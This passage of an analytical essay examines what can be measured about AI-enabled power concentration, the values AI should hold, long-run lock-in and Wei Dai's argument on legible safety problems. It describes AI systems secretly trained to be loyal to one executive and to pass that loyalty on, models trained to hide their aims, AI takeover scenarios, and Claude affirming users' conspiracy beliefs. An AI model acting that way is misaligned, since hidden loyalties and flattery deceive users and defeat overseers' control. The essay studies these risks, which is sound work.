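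Hadshar says so few people have tried to prevent extreme concentration of power that it is hard to tell how tractable the problem is. She is encouraged that almost everyone has an interest in preventing it, including most people who are powerful today, but the economic forces behind it may be very strong. She advises most people to keep the risk in mind instead of working on it directly, partly because clumsy efforts could backfire.

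More money became available in 2026. The only public grant programme Hadshar knew of in September 2025 was worth $4 million. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration*, which closed on 2 July 2026, offered typical grants of $100,000 to $2 million a year in twelve areas. Two $2 million grants would equal the whole earlier programme in a single year. Until February, Forethought's *Expression of interest (power concentration)* also invited newcomers to ask for funding, advice and introductions. But offers of money don't show how many people have taken up the work, and Longview still says too few people work on the problem directly.

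### How a small group could gain power

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar, notes that even dictators need other people to carry out their orders, and argues that AI could remove that need in several ways. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that openly obey one person. The head of an AI company could secretly make a system loyal to himself and have it pass that loyalty on to later systems, until some of them end up in the military. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to hack, plan or design weapons.

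The evidence consists of reasoning, invented scenarios and past coups. Small forces have sometimes been enough for a coup. 80,000 Hours cites the 60 troops who deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967 and the ten soldiers who carried out a coup in Ghana in 1981. Neither country was a long-established democracy, though. Coups are very rare in mature democracies, which Forethought attributes to soldiers staying loyal to democratic institutions and expecting other soldiers to do the same.

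Experiments address only one step of the argument. Researchers have trained models to hide their aims, but in 2025 the deception was basic and easy to discover. The argument also requires AI that outperforms top human experts in areas such as weapons development, strategy and hacking. AI may be closest to that level in hacking, since OpenAI has declared that Astra meets the company's critical threshold for cybersecurity.

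A second argument is that AI could concentrate power without a coup. Ordinary people have bargaining power because governments and companies depend on their work. For example, the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon employs 1.5 million. If AI does the work instead, strikes lose their force, income shifts from workers to the owners of AI, and governments may come to depend on taxes from a few AI companies.

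The main evidence that AI could weaken citizens' influence over their governments is an analogy with states that live off oil, which tend to be less responsive to their citizens because they don't need to tax them. AI could weaken citizens more than oil has, because oil states still need human soldiers and police, whom AI might replace. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still is one, so a government's source of revenue doesn't by itself determine how responsive it is.

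*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) extends the argument to the economy, culture and the state together. Companies that keep people in charge of decisions lose to competitors that don't, and governments face similar pressure from rival countries. Fixing one system can weaken another. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people come to depend on the state just when it no longer needs them. This danger only partly overlaps with power concentration, because nobody has to plan it and power could end up with AI systems instead of a small group of people.

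Kulveit and colleagues draw on economic theory and historical examples, such as the tobacco industry's use of its wealth to influence laws and culture. Those examples show that influence can spread from one system to another, but they can't show what happens when the systems no longer need people, because that has never happened. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of this kind and points out that they all assume AI progress will continue uninterrupted while people gradually lose influence.

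*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a post from Forethought's newsletter, estimates a chance of about 23% that fewer than 25 people will end up controlling humanity's future. This assumes that AI far beyond human ability arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. The figure combines gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates, so it is a clearly stated opinion rather than a measurement.

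### What the available figures show

Market share is the easiest proxy to find. Walmart has the largest revenue of any company, about $680 billion, which is 0.6% of a world economy of $110 trillion. Even that overstates its share, because revenue includes the cost of goods bought from suppliers, while GDP counts only the value each company adds. By this measure, no company is close to dominating the world economy. Within AI, the OECD describes a dynamic market for the large models that other products build on, but lasting risks to competition elsewhere in the supply chain.

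However, sales are a poor measure of a company's most capable AI, because developers use new models internally for months before releasing them. A company could gain a dangerous lead during that time without its sales rising. Market shares also leave out governments, which can take control of a company's technology without buying the company.

The share of national income that goes to workers is a closer measure of bargaining power. Kulveit and colleagues report that it has stayed at around 60% in the United States for over a century, whereas Longview Philanthropy refers to a "long-running decline". The trend depends partly on the period chosen and on how statisticians divide self-employed people's income between wages and profits. A steep fall would be a warning that people were losing leverage, but it wouldn't show who was gaining it, and a stable share wouldn't rule out a coup.

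Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says that one company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes almost every leading AI chip. This makes TSMC a bottleneck that a government could try to control or attack, but TSMC makes the chips for other companies and doesn't decide what runs on them. The same report puts the power capacity of AI data centres at 29.6 gigawatts, about as much as New York state uses at peak demand, but that total doesn't show who controls the capacity.

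Government use of AI is the proxy with the least data. Longview Philanthropy lists the use of AI in critical government functions among the developments that still need tracking. One relevant number is a forecast reported by 80,000 Hours, in which users of the prediction site Metaculus gave a 30% chance that a G20 country will field a lethal weapon system with no human in the loop by 2030. A survey of officials could show how widely they use AI, but it would probably miss secret military and intelligence work, where the stakes are highest. It would also have to distinguish an official who drafts letters with a chatbot from a department that can no longer function without one.

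Researchers have much better data on how people defer to chatbots. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic-led study, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Claude models screened the conversations and rated them for three dangers: that users would form false beliefs, hand over their moral judgements, or let the AI take decisions that ought to reflect their own values. More than 95% of the ratings fell within one level of a human's, but this is a lenient test because the scale has only four levels.

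The most common severe danger was of users adopting false beliefs. It appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300, including some in which Claude confirmed users' beliefs that they were victims of a conspiracy. Signs that a user had actually adopted a false belief appeared in 0.048%. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had a moderate or severe danger of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those on software. Users gave conversations with such dangers a thumbs-up more often than average, which could be a problem if companies train models on these ratings.

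In a separate sample of user-rated conversations, the dangers became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues couldn't tell how much of the rise came from changes in the models and how much from changes in who used them or what those users disclosed.

The study is valuable evidence about individuals but weak evidence about who holds power. A person can come to believe in an imaginary conspiracy without anyone else gaining control over the country, and a person who gets excellent advice from a chatbot can still lose all economic leverage when AI takes over their job. The study could also miss biases that matter a great deal for power. For example, Claude might not detect a slight bias toward the AI company's interests in its own conversations.

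Sharma and colleagues say they would like to measure all forms of disempowerment, but chose one that is "tractable to investigate", and that privacy restrictions limited them to single conversations. Two of them, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, had also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*. Measurability clearly influenced which part of the question the researchers studied, even though they knew about the rest.

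They do suggest a connection between the two. Before AI replaces workers altogether, people may have to compete with teams of humans and AI. If those teams are more productive but their work doesn't reflect the values of the humans in them, the economy could drift away from what people want. The study didn't test whether this happens.

### From a coup to a count of chips

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a small group could use AI to seize a state. Nobody can test this by experiment, so the researcher instead asks how concentrated computing power is.

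Competition authorities often summarise market shares with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the percentages. In an invented country, five companies own 30%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 10% of the computing power:

30² + 25² + 20² + 15² + 10² = 2,250

The index would be 10,000 with a single owner. If the two largest companies merge, it rises to 3,750. But it stays at 2,250 if the largest company replaces nearly all its staff with AI that obeys only the chief executive, or if the president quietly gains control over what all five companies do with their chips. Forethought worries most about these last two changes.

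To get from the index back to the original question, the researcher has to assume several more things.

| Link in the argument | Evidence so far | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| More computing power gives one developer much better AI than its rivals | DeepSeek's V3 did about as well as leading American models on many tests with relatively little computation | Whether a large lead in computing power would become a lasting lead in ability |
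| A few people control that AI without effective oversight | Executives already have great authority over their companies | Whether staff, boards or officials would notice and stop misuse |
| The AI helps them break the law | Researchers have trained models with simple hidden aims | Whether a sophisticated loyalty would survive a serious audit |
| The AI gives them enough force | Small groups of soldiers have carried out coups | Whether AI could hack, build or command a sufficient force |
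| Nobody else stops them | Other forces have sometimes stood aside during coups | Whether that would happen in a mature democracy |

Suppose the researcher finds that computing power has become more concentrated, and that this raises the chance of one developer having a large lead from 20% to 40%. If each of the other four links has a 50% chance of holding, given the ones before it, the chance of a coup by this route is:

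- **Before:** 0.2 × 0.5⁴ = 1.25%
- **After:** 0.4 × 0.5⁴ = 2.5%

If each of those links has a 90% chance, the same finding raises the risk from about 13% to 26%. If each has a 10% chance, it raises the risk from 0.002% to 0.004%. The risk doubles in every case, but the increase is 13 percentage points in one and almost nothing in another. More precise data on chips wouldn't tell the researcher which case is closest to the truth.

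A low index wouldn't be very reassuring either, because a head of state who controls automated soldiers could stage a coup even if a dozen companies had equal computing power. Most of the 23 percentage points of risk in nonplus's estimate involve a head of government, and about 8 come from routes that involve only an AI company's leader. Someone who accepts those guesses should care less about each company's share of computing power and more about each country's, since one of the two largest routes is an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI.

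The proxy already influences what people recommend. 80,000 Hours suggests building data centres in democracies outside the United States so that more countries have the power to run AI. Longview Philanthropy wants to fund similar work but also asks for research on what the geographic distribution of computing power implies for extreme concentration of power. Without that research, it is hard to say how much each new data centre would improve safety.

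### What researchers could study now

Longview's list of twelve areas is a useful overview of the possible research. Some areas, such as designing institutions for a world in which few people work, offer little to measure. Others suit experiments that would directly test the links in the table.

Researchers could measure, for example, how well auditors detect secret loyalties in AI models. One team could train a loyalty into a model while another tries to find it, with different amounts of access to the model and its training data. This would help test Forethought's concern that auditors with too little access would miss a secret loyalty. Researchers have begun to audit models for hidden aims, but auditing is harder when the auditor's own AI is much weaker than the developer's.

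Experimenters could also give models orders that look official but that a court would probably find unlawful, and count how often the models comply. Deciding what an AI should do when an order appears valid is harder. Longview, which wants work on making AI follow the law, points out that people have to make that decision first.

Other proposals would track changes across society over time. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI mostly makes, and the complexity of legislation. Legislative complexity would be a weak warning by itself, since laws can get longer for many reasons. Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, recommend tracking how many humans remain in "decisive coalitions", the groups whose agreement is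 enough to settle a decision. They also recommend that organisations assess whether humans could be put back in charge. A tax office, for example, could test this by working without its AI for a week.

This is more relevant than market shares, because the arguments about coups and bargaining power both depend on whether leaders still need other people's cooperation. It also takes more work, because researchers would have to find out who can actually block a decision in each institution, which an organisation chart may not show.

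Some researchers are trying to combine several measures. In *The AI Power Disparity Index*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues say that little attention has gone to concretely measuring shifts in power around AI, and they propose a compound measure. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, has funded a project to build an index of how AI enables power concentration under different types of government. Anyone who builds such an index has to decide how much weight to give each part, and giving computing power a large weight assumes an answer to the question that the worked example left open.

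For some subjects, the main obstacle is secrecy. Longview wants people to monitor deals between governments and AI companies, but expects the important ones may be hidden. Researchers know how to read contracts, so they would need access more than a new method.

Other questions need conceptual work before they can be measured. In *New 80k problem profile*, a post about her article, Hadshar says she found "surprisingly little analysis" of how AI could damage people's ability to understand what is happening and act together. She thinks this might be extremely important, because people who lose that ability may be unable to resist anything else. She also wants to know which of coups, gradual disempowerment and the loss of economic leverage matters most. People also disagree about what they are trying to prevent, since some worry about a single ruler and others about thousands of people with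 unchecked power.

Longview's criteria may make this kind of work harder to fund. Longview admits that it lacks detailed forecasts of how power concentration could unfold, yet it says excellent proposals have short feedback loops and produce useful results within months. These criteria make sense if the danger is close, but they favour questions that already have data. Longview softens them by including foundational research among its priorities and accepting that some projects will fail.

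Hadshar also warns that describing in detail how a small group could take power might give somebody ideas. She considers transparency measures and audits safer to work on because they are harder to misuse. Since audits are easier to measure than most of this subject, caution alone could lead a researcher to measurable work.

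## What can and cannot be measured about the choice of values and the long-run future?

Researchers can ask people about their values and record which values appear in what AI systems write. Neither method can settle which values AI systems should have, although both provide facts that a good answer has to take into account. The long-run future raises the same difficulty, because comparing possible futures requires deciding what would make one better than another.

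### What people want from AI

AI developers have tried to base some of their models' principles on public opinion. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) describes an early attempt. Researchers gathered principles from a representative sample of American adults and trained a language model to follow them. For comparison, they trained a second model on the principles Anthropic had written for Claude.

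OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a more international exercise with about 1,000 people in 19 countries. OpenAI wanted to compare their views with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. Without reading the document, each participant ranked four possible answers to each of between 5 and 20 prompts on sensitive subjects and explained their choices. A model then ranked the same answers by applying the Model Spec.

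On average, people agreed with the model about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. The disagreements mostly concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% may overstate how well the document matches public opinion. OpenAI had trained the ranking model on data about human preferences, so the model might rank answers as people do even where the document is vague. All the participants could read English, and about a third lived in the United States. They judged each answer in isolation, so someone could support letting models write erotica without considering how to keep it from children.

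A larger survey would solve only some of these problems. Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans and found that 64% feared AI would cause job losses. For a random sample of that size, the margin of error is about 0.4 percentage points, compared with about 3 points for 1,000 people. But knowing more precisely how many people hold a view doesn't help anyone judge whether the view is right.

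People's answers about their values can also change quickly. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) randomly assigned 200 adults to four groups. Three groups discussed a dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini before writing advice about it, while the fourth read a fixed AI-written response. Everyone filled in a questionnaire about their values before, during and after this stage. The conversations temporarily shifted people's priorities toward a more personal focus. Because the fourth group also read AI-written advice, the study separates the effect of conversation from the effect of reading such advice. A survey of public values could therefore get different results depending on whether people had just been talking to a chatbot.

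### What AI systems express

The largest study of the values an AI system expresses in use covers a week of Claude conversations from February 2025. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) started with 700,000 conversations and kept the 308,210 in which Claude's answers depended more on judgement than on facts. A Claude model then listed the values in each conversation. For example, if a user complained that their job didn't match their role and Claude suggested ways to reshape it, the model might record "personal agency".

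Huang and colleagues found 3,307 different values. The most common were helpfulness (23.4% of the conversations), professionalism (22.9%), and transparency (17.4%). Others depended heavily on the subject. "Healthy boundaries" came up especially often in relationship advice, and "historical accuracy" in discussions of controversial events.

The researchers also recorded how Claude responded to its users' values. In the 64% of conversations where users showed any, Claude supported those values about two-thirds of the time and strongly resisted them about 5% of the time. Most of the strong resistance came when users wanted something that probably broke Anthropic's rules, such as hacking techniques.

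This is good evidence of how Claude talked to people that week. Human reviewers who checked a sample agreed with 98.8% of the values the model had listed. But using Claude to assess Claude may bias the results, since Anthropic's training could predispose it to see helpfulness. Hardly anyone objects to the most common values, such as professionalism, so they reveal little about contested moral questions. And a study of chats can't establish whether a model that writes honestly would also act honestly when working alone on a long task.

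The values the study found matched Anthropic's aim of making Claude "helpful, harmless, honest". That suggests the training broadly worked, but it doesn't show that Anthropic chose the right aim. If a company trained a model to value obedience to the chief executive, the same kind of study would find that the model often expressed that value.

### From facts to principles

The philosopher David Hume observed that writers often slip from claims about what is to claims about what ought to be without explaining the step. That step requires at least one premise about values, which a survey can't supply.

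LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that OpenAI turned down two changes favoured by participants in its exercise, which would have allowed political content tailored to particular audiences and erotica for adults. On political content, the company worried about large-scale targeted persuasion, a danger that participants judging one answer at a time had no particular reason to consider.

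Suppose 70% of participants wanted to allow tailored political messages. OpenAI would need a premise such as "a model should do what most people want" to turn that into a rule, and a different one to keep the restriction, such as "a model should not help anyone manipulate voters, even if most people would allow it". The 70% figure is not evidence for either premise. OpenAI could ask people whether the majority should decide, but it would then have to decide whether to accept the majority's answer.

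Facts can still narrow the choice considerably. Some moral disagreements come from different beliefs about the facts or from mistakes in reasoning that people would admit if someone pointed them out. Researchers could test whether tailored messages change more votes than ordinary ones. If they don't, much of the case for the restriction disappears. Researchers could also explain the risk of mass manipulation to participants, let them debate it, and ask them again a month later. If support fell from 70% to 30% and stayed there, the original majority would be a poor guide to what people want. If people in very different countries came to the same view after hearing the arguments, OpenAI would have less reason to worry about imposing its values on them.

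These findings matter only to someone who already thinks that consequences, considered opinions or broad agreement should count, but almost everyone does. People still disagree about how much each should count. If tailored messages mislead some voters and help others find a candidate who shares their concerns, no experiment can determine how many voters must be helped to make up for each one misled.

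People might also keep disagreeing however long they reflected. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, an essay series partly written with Fin Moorhouse and Philip Trammell, argues that people who start with different values and reflect in different ways could end up far apart without making any factual or logical mistakes. Somebody has to choose how the reflection works, including how long it lasts and whose arguments people hear. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, a single conversation with a chatbot changed people's answers, so that choice could affect the result.

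Even complete agreement among people could leave out others who are affected. MacAskill points out that factory farms slaughter over 70 billion land animals a year, and that chickens can't organise or go on strike as mistreated groups of people have done. Digital minds, if they ever exist, might be able to answer a survey, but their answers might only reflect what their designers wanted, because the designers could make them content with any treatment.

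AI companies combine public opinion with their own judgement. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes public feedback as one of several influences on the document. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's long account of the values it wants Claude to have, lists several Claude models among its authors. Values that earlier Claude models acquired in training may therefore have influenced the principles for later ones.

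A company that adopted whatever the majority preferred because it could measure that would be showing clear streetlight bias, but OpenAI didn't do this. Still, it is easy to confuse the question of what people prefer with the question of whose values AI should follow. LLMBase's article says the survey addresses the challenge of "determining whose values should guide AI behavior", but the survey's results show only what the participants preferred.

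### Survival and what comes after

MacAskill's argument about the long-run future starts from a simple formula:

value of the future = *S* × *F*

*S* is the chance that humanity gets through this century without a catastrophe that leaves the future almost worthless, such as extinction. *F*, for "flourishing", is how good the future will be on average if we do get through, as a share of the best future we could realistically achieve. (MacAskill defines that as a future so good that we would have only a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing better.)

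Suppose *S* is 0.8 and *F* is 0.1, which is close to what MacAskill believes. The future is then worth 0.08. Making survival certain would raise it to 0.10, a gain of 0.02. Making sure that a surviving humanity achieved the best feasible future would raise it to 0.80, a gain of 0.72, which is 36 times as much. The comparison changes a great deal with other inputs:

| *S* | *F* | Gain from making survival certain | Gain from achieving the best future if we survive | Second gain relative to the first |
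|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.72 | 36 times |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 9 times |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 4 times |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.4 times |

Flourishing offers the larger possible gain whenever *S* is greater than *F*. In *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival*, a discussion of the essays, MacAskill says that if someone puts *F* at 10%, the risk of catastrophe this century only has to be below 90% for this part of the argument to work.

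There is some evidence about *S*. MacAskill cites a survey of thousands of AI researchers, Metaculus predictions and a forecasting tournament. These are all opinions, since nobody can observe how often civilisations survive. But forecasters can build up a record on shorter-term questions, which gives some indication of whose opinions to trust.

No comparable evidence exists for *F*, because estimating it requires a view about what is valuable. If people lived freely and comfortably on Earth for millions of years but never settled space, someone who thinks the value of the future grows with the number of happy lives might score that future close to 0, since other star systems could support vastly more people. Someone who cares mainly about whether people have good lives might score it at 0.9. These two people could agree on every fact about this future, and their scores would still put them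 in different rows of the table.

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that *F* is low partly because many separate things have to go right, including how we treat digital minds and what we do with the resources of space. If these factors multiply, a future that got half the possible value on each of five factors would achieve 0.5⁵, or about 3%, of the possible value overall. Whether they multiply is a question about values.

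The formula also treats survival and flourishing as separate, though they may be connected. MacAskill and Trammell imagine that the world is equally likely to be well run, with *F* at 19% and a 2% risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with *F* at 1% and a 38% risk. The average *F* is 10%. But if someone prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, there is a 95% chance that the world is the badly run one, and the expected *F* falls to 1.9%. Saving the world would then be worth only about a fifth of what the simple formula implies.

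A large possible gain doesn't by itself make flourishing the better thing to work on. MacAskill and Trammell guess that flourishing offers about 100 times as much room for improvement as survival and is 10 to 100 times more neglected, but also 10 to 100 times less tractable. Taken literally, those guesses make work on flourishing 10 to 1,000 times as valuable as work on survival. The two conclude only that it is "at least in the same ballpark", and MacAskill calls the doubt about tractability the strongest argument against his view. Their caution seems right, because multiplying guesses doesn't make them more reliable.

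### How long could an outcome last?

Work on flourishing matters for the distant future only if its effects last. Lock-in happens when an outcome becomes very hard to reverse. MacAskill borrows a more exact definition from Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, who say that a feature of the world locks in when uncertainty about how it will eventually turn out falls sharply. For example, a world government could lock in the values behind its laws and still change the laws many times.

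They argue that advanced AI could make this possible. A dominant government could train an AI to enforce its constitution, give the AI control of the army and police, and store copies in many places. If the AI seemed to drift from its original goals, the government could load an old copy and compare the two. MacAskill says this would be like asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what the American Constitution means.

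Historical cases can show how long institutions last without such technology, and why they end. MacAskill notes that American liberal values have survived in recognisable form for over 250 years. The destruction of a religion can last even longer. Pope Innocent III launched a crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, in 1209. Catharism had disappeared from Europe by 1350 and hasn't become a significant religion since.

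These examples are striking, but looking only at famous cases would lead historians to overestimate how often institutions last. They would need a sample that included institutions that soon failed, and a record of what ended each one. By MacAskill's argument, advanced AI could remove several common causes, such as the death of leaders, successors with different values, rebellion and foreign conquest, though history can't show whether it actually would. If most institutions ended for those reasons, the past would be a poor guide to a world with advanced AI. AI might make less difference if most ended because their leaders fell out with one another.

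Mathematical models help clarify what lasting control would require. The table below compares three invented regimes that are each ten years old and currently have a 2% yearly risk of collapse. In the second and third, the risk falls smoothly over time.

| Yearly risk of collapse | Chance of lasting another 100 years | Another 1,000 years | Another million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 2% | About 13% | About 2 in a billion | Practically zero |
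| Halves each time the regime's age doubles | About 60% | About 40% | About 10% |
| Halves every ten years | About 75% | About 75% | About 75% |

The third regime has a good chance of lasting forever, as long as its risk keeps falling at that rate. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". A government that is secure for ten years uses that time to make itself secure for another twenty, and so on. The second regime also becomes safer as it ages, but it will eventually collapse. It is almost as likely as the third to last its first century, so surviving that long would be only weak evidence of which kind a regime was. The model shows how fast the risk would have to fall, but whether any government could make it fall that fast depends on future technology and politics.

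Simulations have a similar weakness. Suppose simulated people talk to an AI every week, and each conversation moves their values one point toward the AI's. If half of the accumulated change wears off between conversations, the total levels off at two points. If only a tenth wears off, it levels off at ten. Experiments like *Deflecting the Value Compass* can measure the effect of one conversation, and longer experiments could measure how fast it fades. These measurements would make the simulation much more useful for predicting the next few years, but it would still be of little use for predicting later centuries, when people might use very different AI systems or have learned to resist their influence.

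Researchers can also track whether later decisions copy early ones. President Biden's computing threshold, for example, outlasted his executive order because California put the same number in its law. MacAskill thinks rules about space could have much larger effects. A 2015 American law lets citizens and companies own resources they extract from asteroids and the Moon, and this may influence how governments later divide other star systems. Lawyers can check whether new treaties copy the rule. But copying over a decade is weak evidence of an effect over centuries, especially if whoever reaches the stars first can ignore the treaties.

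### Do the effects wash out?

Sceptics argue that our actions have no predictable effect on the very distant future. Wars, inventions and new ideas keep changing the course of history, so any influence we have now will eventually "wash out". Many of them make an exception for extinction, because it is permanent. On this view, people who care about the distant future should concentrate on human survival and leave the quality of that future to later generations.

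MacAskill replies that the exception is less clear than it looks. He thinks that if humans died out, another species on Earth would more likely than not build a civilisation eventually, and that aliens would otherwise be about as likely as not to settle our part of the universe. If these replacements were just as good as us, preventing human extinction would be worth about 75% less than it first appears. Anyone who values it more highly than that must believe that human civilisation would be better than its replacements. That is a judgement about the quality of a distant future, which the sceptic says nobody can make. The same applies to AI takeover, since AI systems that replaced us would probably build their own civilisation.

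This is a good argument against treating AI takeover as a special case, but it doesn't prove that we can predict the effects of other actions. A thorough sceptic could accept it and become less confident about the value of preventing extinction too.

MacAskill also replies that history may become less changeable. A roulette ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins, then settles in one slot. If AI lets rulers live indefinitely, choose the values of the next generation and prevent rebellions, the world could settle in a similar way, perhaps within our lifetimes. He estimates that uncertainty about the value of the future, measured as variance, will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover. The estimate is his own judgement and depends heavily on AI advancing as far and as fast as he expects.

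MacAskill says that a full answer to the sceptic requires an effect that is avoidable, lasts extremely long and predictably changes the expected value of the future. His account of lock-in mainly supports the claim that effects could last. It is harder to predict whether they would be good. He suggests that the American founders may have shaped the distant future, if the United States leads in AI and builds liberal values into the institutions that follow. But the founders couldn't have foreseen AI, so a sceptic could reasonably call that influence luck. MacAskill expects that many of the actions he proposes will prove misguided or even harmful.

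The prediction is easier for outcomes that most moral views condemn, such as a permanent global dictatorship. MacAskill also recommends making important decisions temporary, which doesn't require knowing which values are best. His example is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network. Its members started with interim agreements, began negotiating permanent ones after five years, and brought them into force four years later. Intelsat is only one success, and governments sometimes keep renewing "temporary" laws for decades. Researchers could count how often that happens and study which kinds of expiry clause lead people to reconsider.

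## Is it worse to neglect hard questions or to answer them badly?

Neglecting a question does harm only if someone could have found a useful answer in time, while a bad answer has to be acted on to do harm. Suppose a good plan for controlling automated armies would lower the risk of a coup by 2 percentage points, and a bad plan would raise it by 1. If a government can't tell good plans from bad ones and adopts every plan researchers produce, the research reduces the risk on average only if more than a third of the plans are good. If officials can recognise and reject half of the bad plans, that threshold falls to a fifth.

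Much of the disagreement about hard questions is therefore about how often work on them is good, and whether anyone can tell. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography and AI safety, claims that work on well-understood questions can itself do harm.

### Wei Dai's argument

In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025), Wei Dai calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can readily understand it. An illegible problem is one they are likely to miss, because it is obscure, hard to follow or in a common blind spot. He published the argument on 4 November 2025, and it has four steps:

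1. Leaders are unlikely to release an AI, or allow its release, while a problem they understand looks unsolved.
2. Solving such a problem therefore brings the release closer.
3. Leaders won't wait for a problem they don't understand.
4. An earlier release leaves less time to solve the illegible problems or explain them to anyone.

Wei Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems does little to prevent an existential catastrophe and may make one more likely, much as work on AI capabilities does. Making an illegible problem legible would be "almost as good as solving it", because leaders would then wait for a solution. He thinks this is more useful than trying to solve the problem directly, since companies are unlikely to adopt a solution to a problem they don't recognise.

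Legibility and measurability often go together, but they are different. One of Wei Dai's examples of a legible problem is stopping chatbots from helping terrorists build biological weapons, and companies can test whether their chatbots do this. But leaders can also understand the idea of human extinction without any data on it, and a researcher could measure a flaw too subtle for leaders to understand. Dai expects that problems illegible to leaders will also be illegible to researchers and funders, and so will attract few people.

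After readers asked for examples of illegible problems, Wei Dai published *Problems I've tried to legibilize* (2025), a list of 25 problems he had tried to make people understand over the years.

| Group | Entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Philosophical problems | 6 | What moral claims mean; how philosophy makes progress |
| Flaws in particular ideas | 8 | Utilitarianism; corrigibility, the idea of building AI that accepts correction |
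| Human nature and AI | 4 | Power corrupting the people who gain it through AI; AI manipulating people |
| Strategy | 7 | Easier coordination leading to concentrated power; short pauses in AI development achieving little |

He says some of these are now better understood, while others remain obscure to many of the people who matter. The list overlaps with the questions of power and values that macrostrategy researchers worry about, but much of it is more abstract than anything on Forethought's agenda.

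### Would leaders wait?

Many readers welcomed the argument. The most common objection was to its first step, which one commenter named "the halt assumption". The commenter pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with Elon Musk's xAI about a week after its chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". Another expected competition to push leaders into releasing a system even if someone had clearly shown them a 20% chance of catastrophe. In a discussion of Wei Dai's list, a third argued that investors would pressure or replace a leader who slowed down. Wei Dai agreed that markets are a problem and suggested overriding them through regulation and international agreements.

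An invented example shows how much this step matters. An AI will be safe only if its developer has solved both a well-known problem and an obscure one before releasing it. The developer will solve the well-known problem in four years, or in three if outside researchers help. Each year before the release, there is a 10% chance that someone solves the obscure one.

- **If leaders wait for the known problem:** helping lowers the chance of a safe release from 34% (1 − 0.9⁴) to 27% (1 − 0.9³).
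- **If competition forces a release after three years regardless:** helping raises the chance from zero to 27%.

With these numbers, helping does harm only if leaders are more than about 79% likely to wait. If the known problem would have taken ten years without help, this threshold drops to about 42%.

Anthropic's behaviour in 2026 gives some support to both sides. Fortune (2026) reported on 7 April that the company didn't plan to make its Mythos Preview model generally available, but hoped to release models of that class widely once it had new safeguards. Its main concern was hacking, a very legible problem. On 9 June, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), it released Fable 5, a model of the same class that passes risky requests to a weaker model. Anthropic therefore waited nine weeks, until it thought it had solved the problem, as we would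 expect from Wei Dai's argument.

The government also acted on a problem it could understand. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*, the government issued an export control directive on 12 June after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic temporarily suspended access to the model.

But in February the same company had given up a promise to wait as long as necessary. Its original safety policy committed it to pausing development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the new version dropped this promise, partly because an executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Together with OpenAI's two-week pause in training, these events suggest that leaders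 will delay for weeks over a danger they understand, but that competition makes them unlikely to delay for years.

That is a problem for Wei Dai, whose own list includes the claim that short pauses are worth surprisingly little because AI could go wrong in so many separate ways. If nine more weeks would hardly help anyone solve the problems of metaethics, then work that shortens a delay by that much does little harm.

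Some legible problems may not delay a release even if they go unsolved. Wei Dai wrote that he had felt "inexplicably bad" on hearing that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith was joining Anthropic, where Carlsmith went on to co-write Claude's constitution. One commenter replied that the company was extremely unlikely to slow down because of a poor description of how its models should behave, so without Carlsmith the description would be worse and dangerous AI would arrive just as fast. In reply to a similar objection, Wei Dai restricted his argument to problems that are "actually likely to gate deployment". This version is more plausible, but it applies to much less research.

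The same commenter argued that the best time to work on a risk may be when it has just become legible, since researchers can then run experiments on it. Wei Dai himself mentions alignment researcher Paul Christiano's counterargument that people sometimes have to solve a legible problem before they can make progress on a less legible one. John Wentworth, whose account of streetlighting in alignment research appeared earlier, thinks that solutions to legible problems often make the illegible ones worse. He also distrusts arguing against an obvious improvement on the grounds that other people will respond badly to it.

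Someone could also accept all of Wei Dai's argument and still want more testing, especially for dangers that leaders haven't noticed. The argument is against solving legible problems, and a capability test reveals problems without solving them. A test that finds a new danger gives leaders a reason to wait, and one commenter noted that repeated failures to defend AI systems against attack could support more cautious policy.

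### Why some people want to stay near the data

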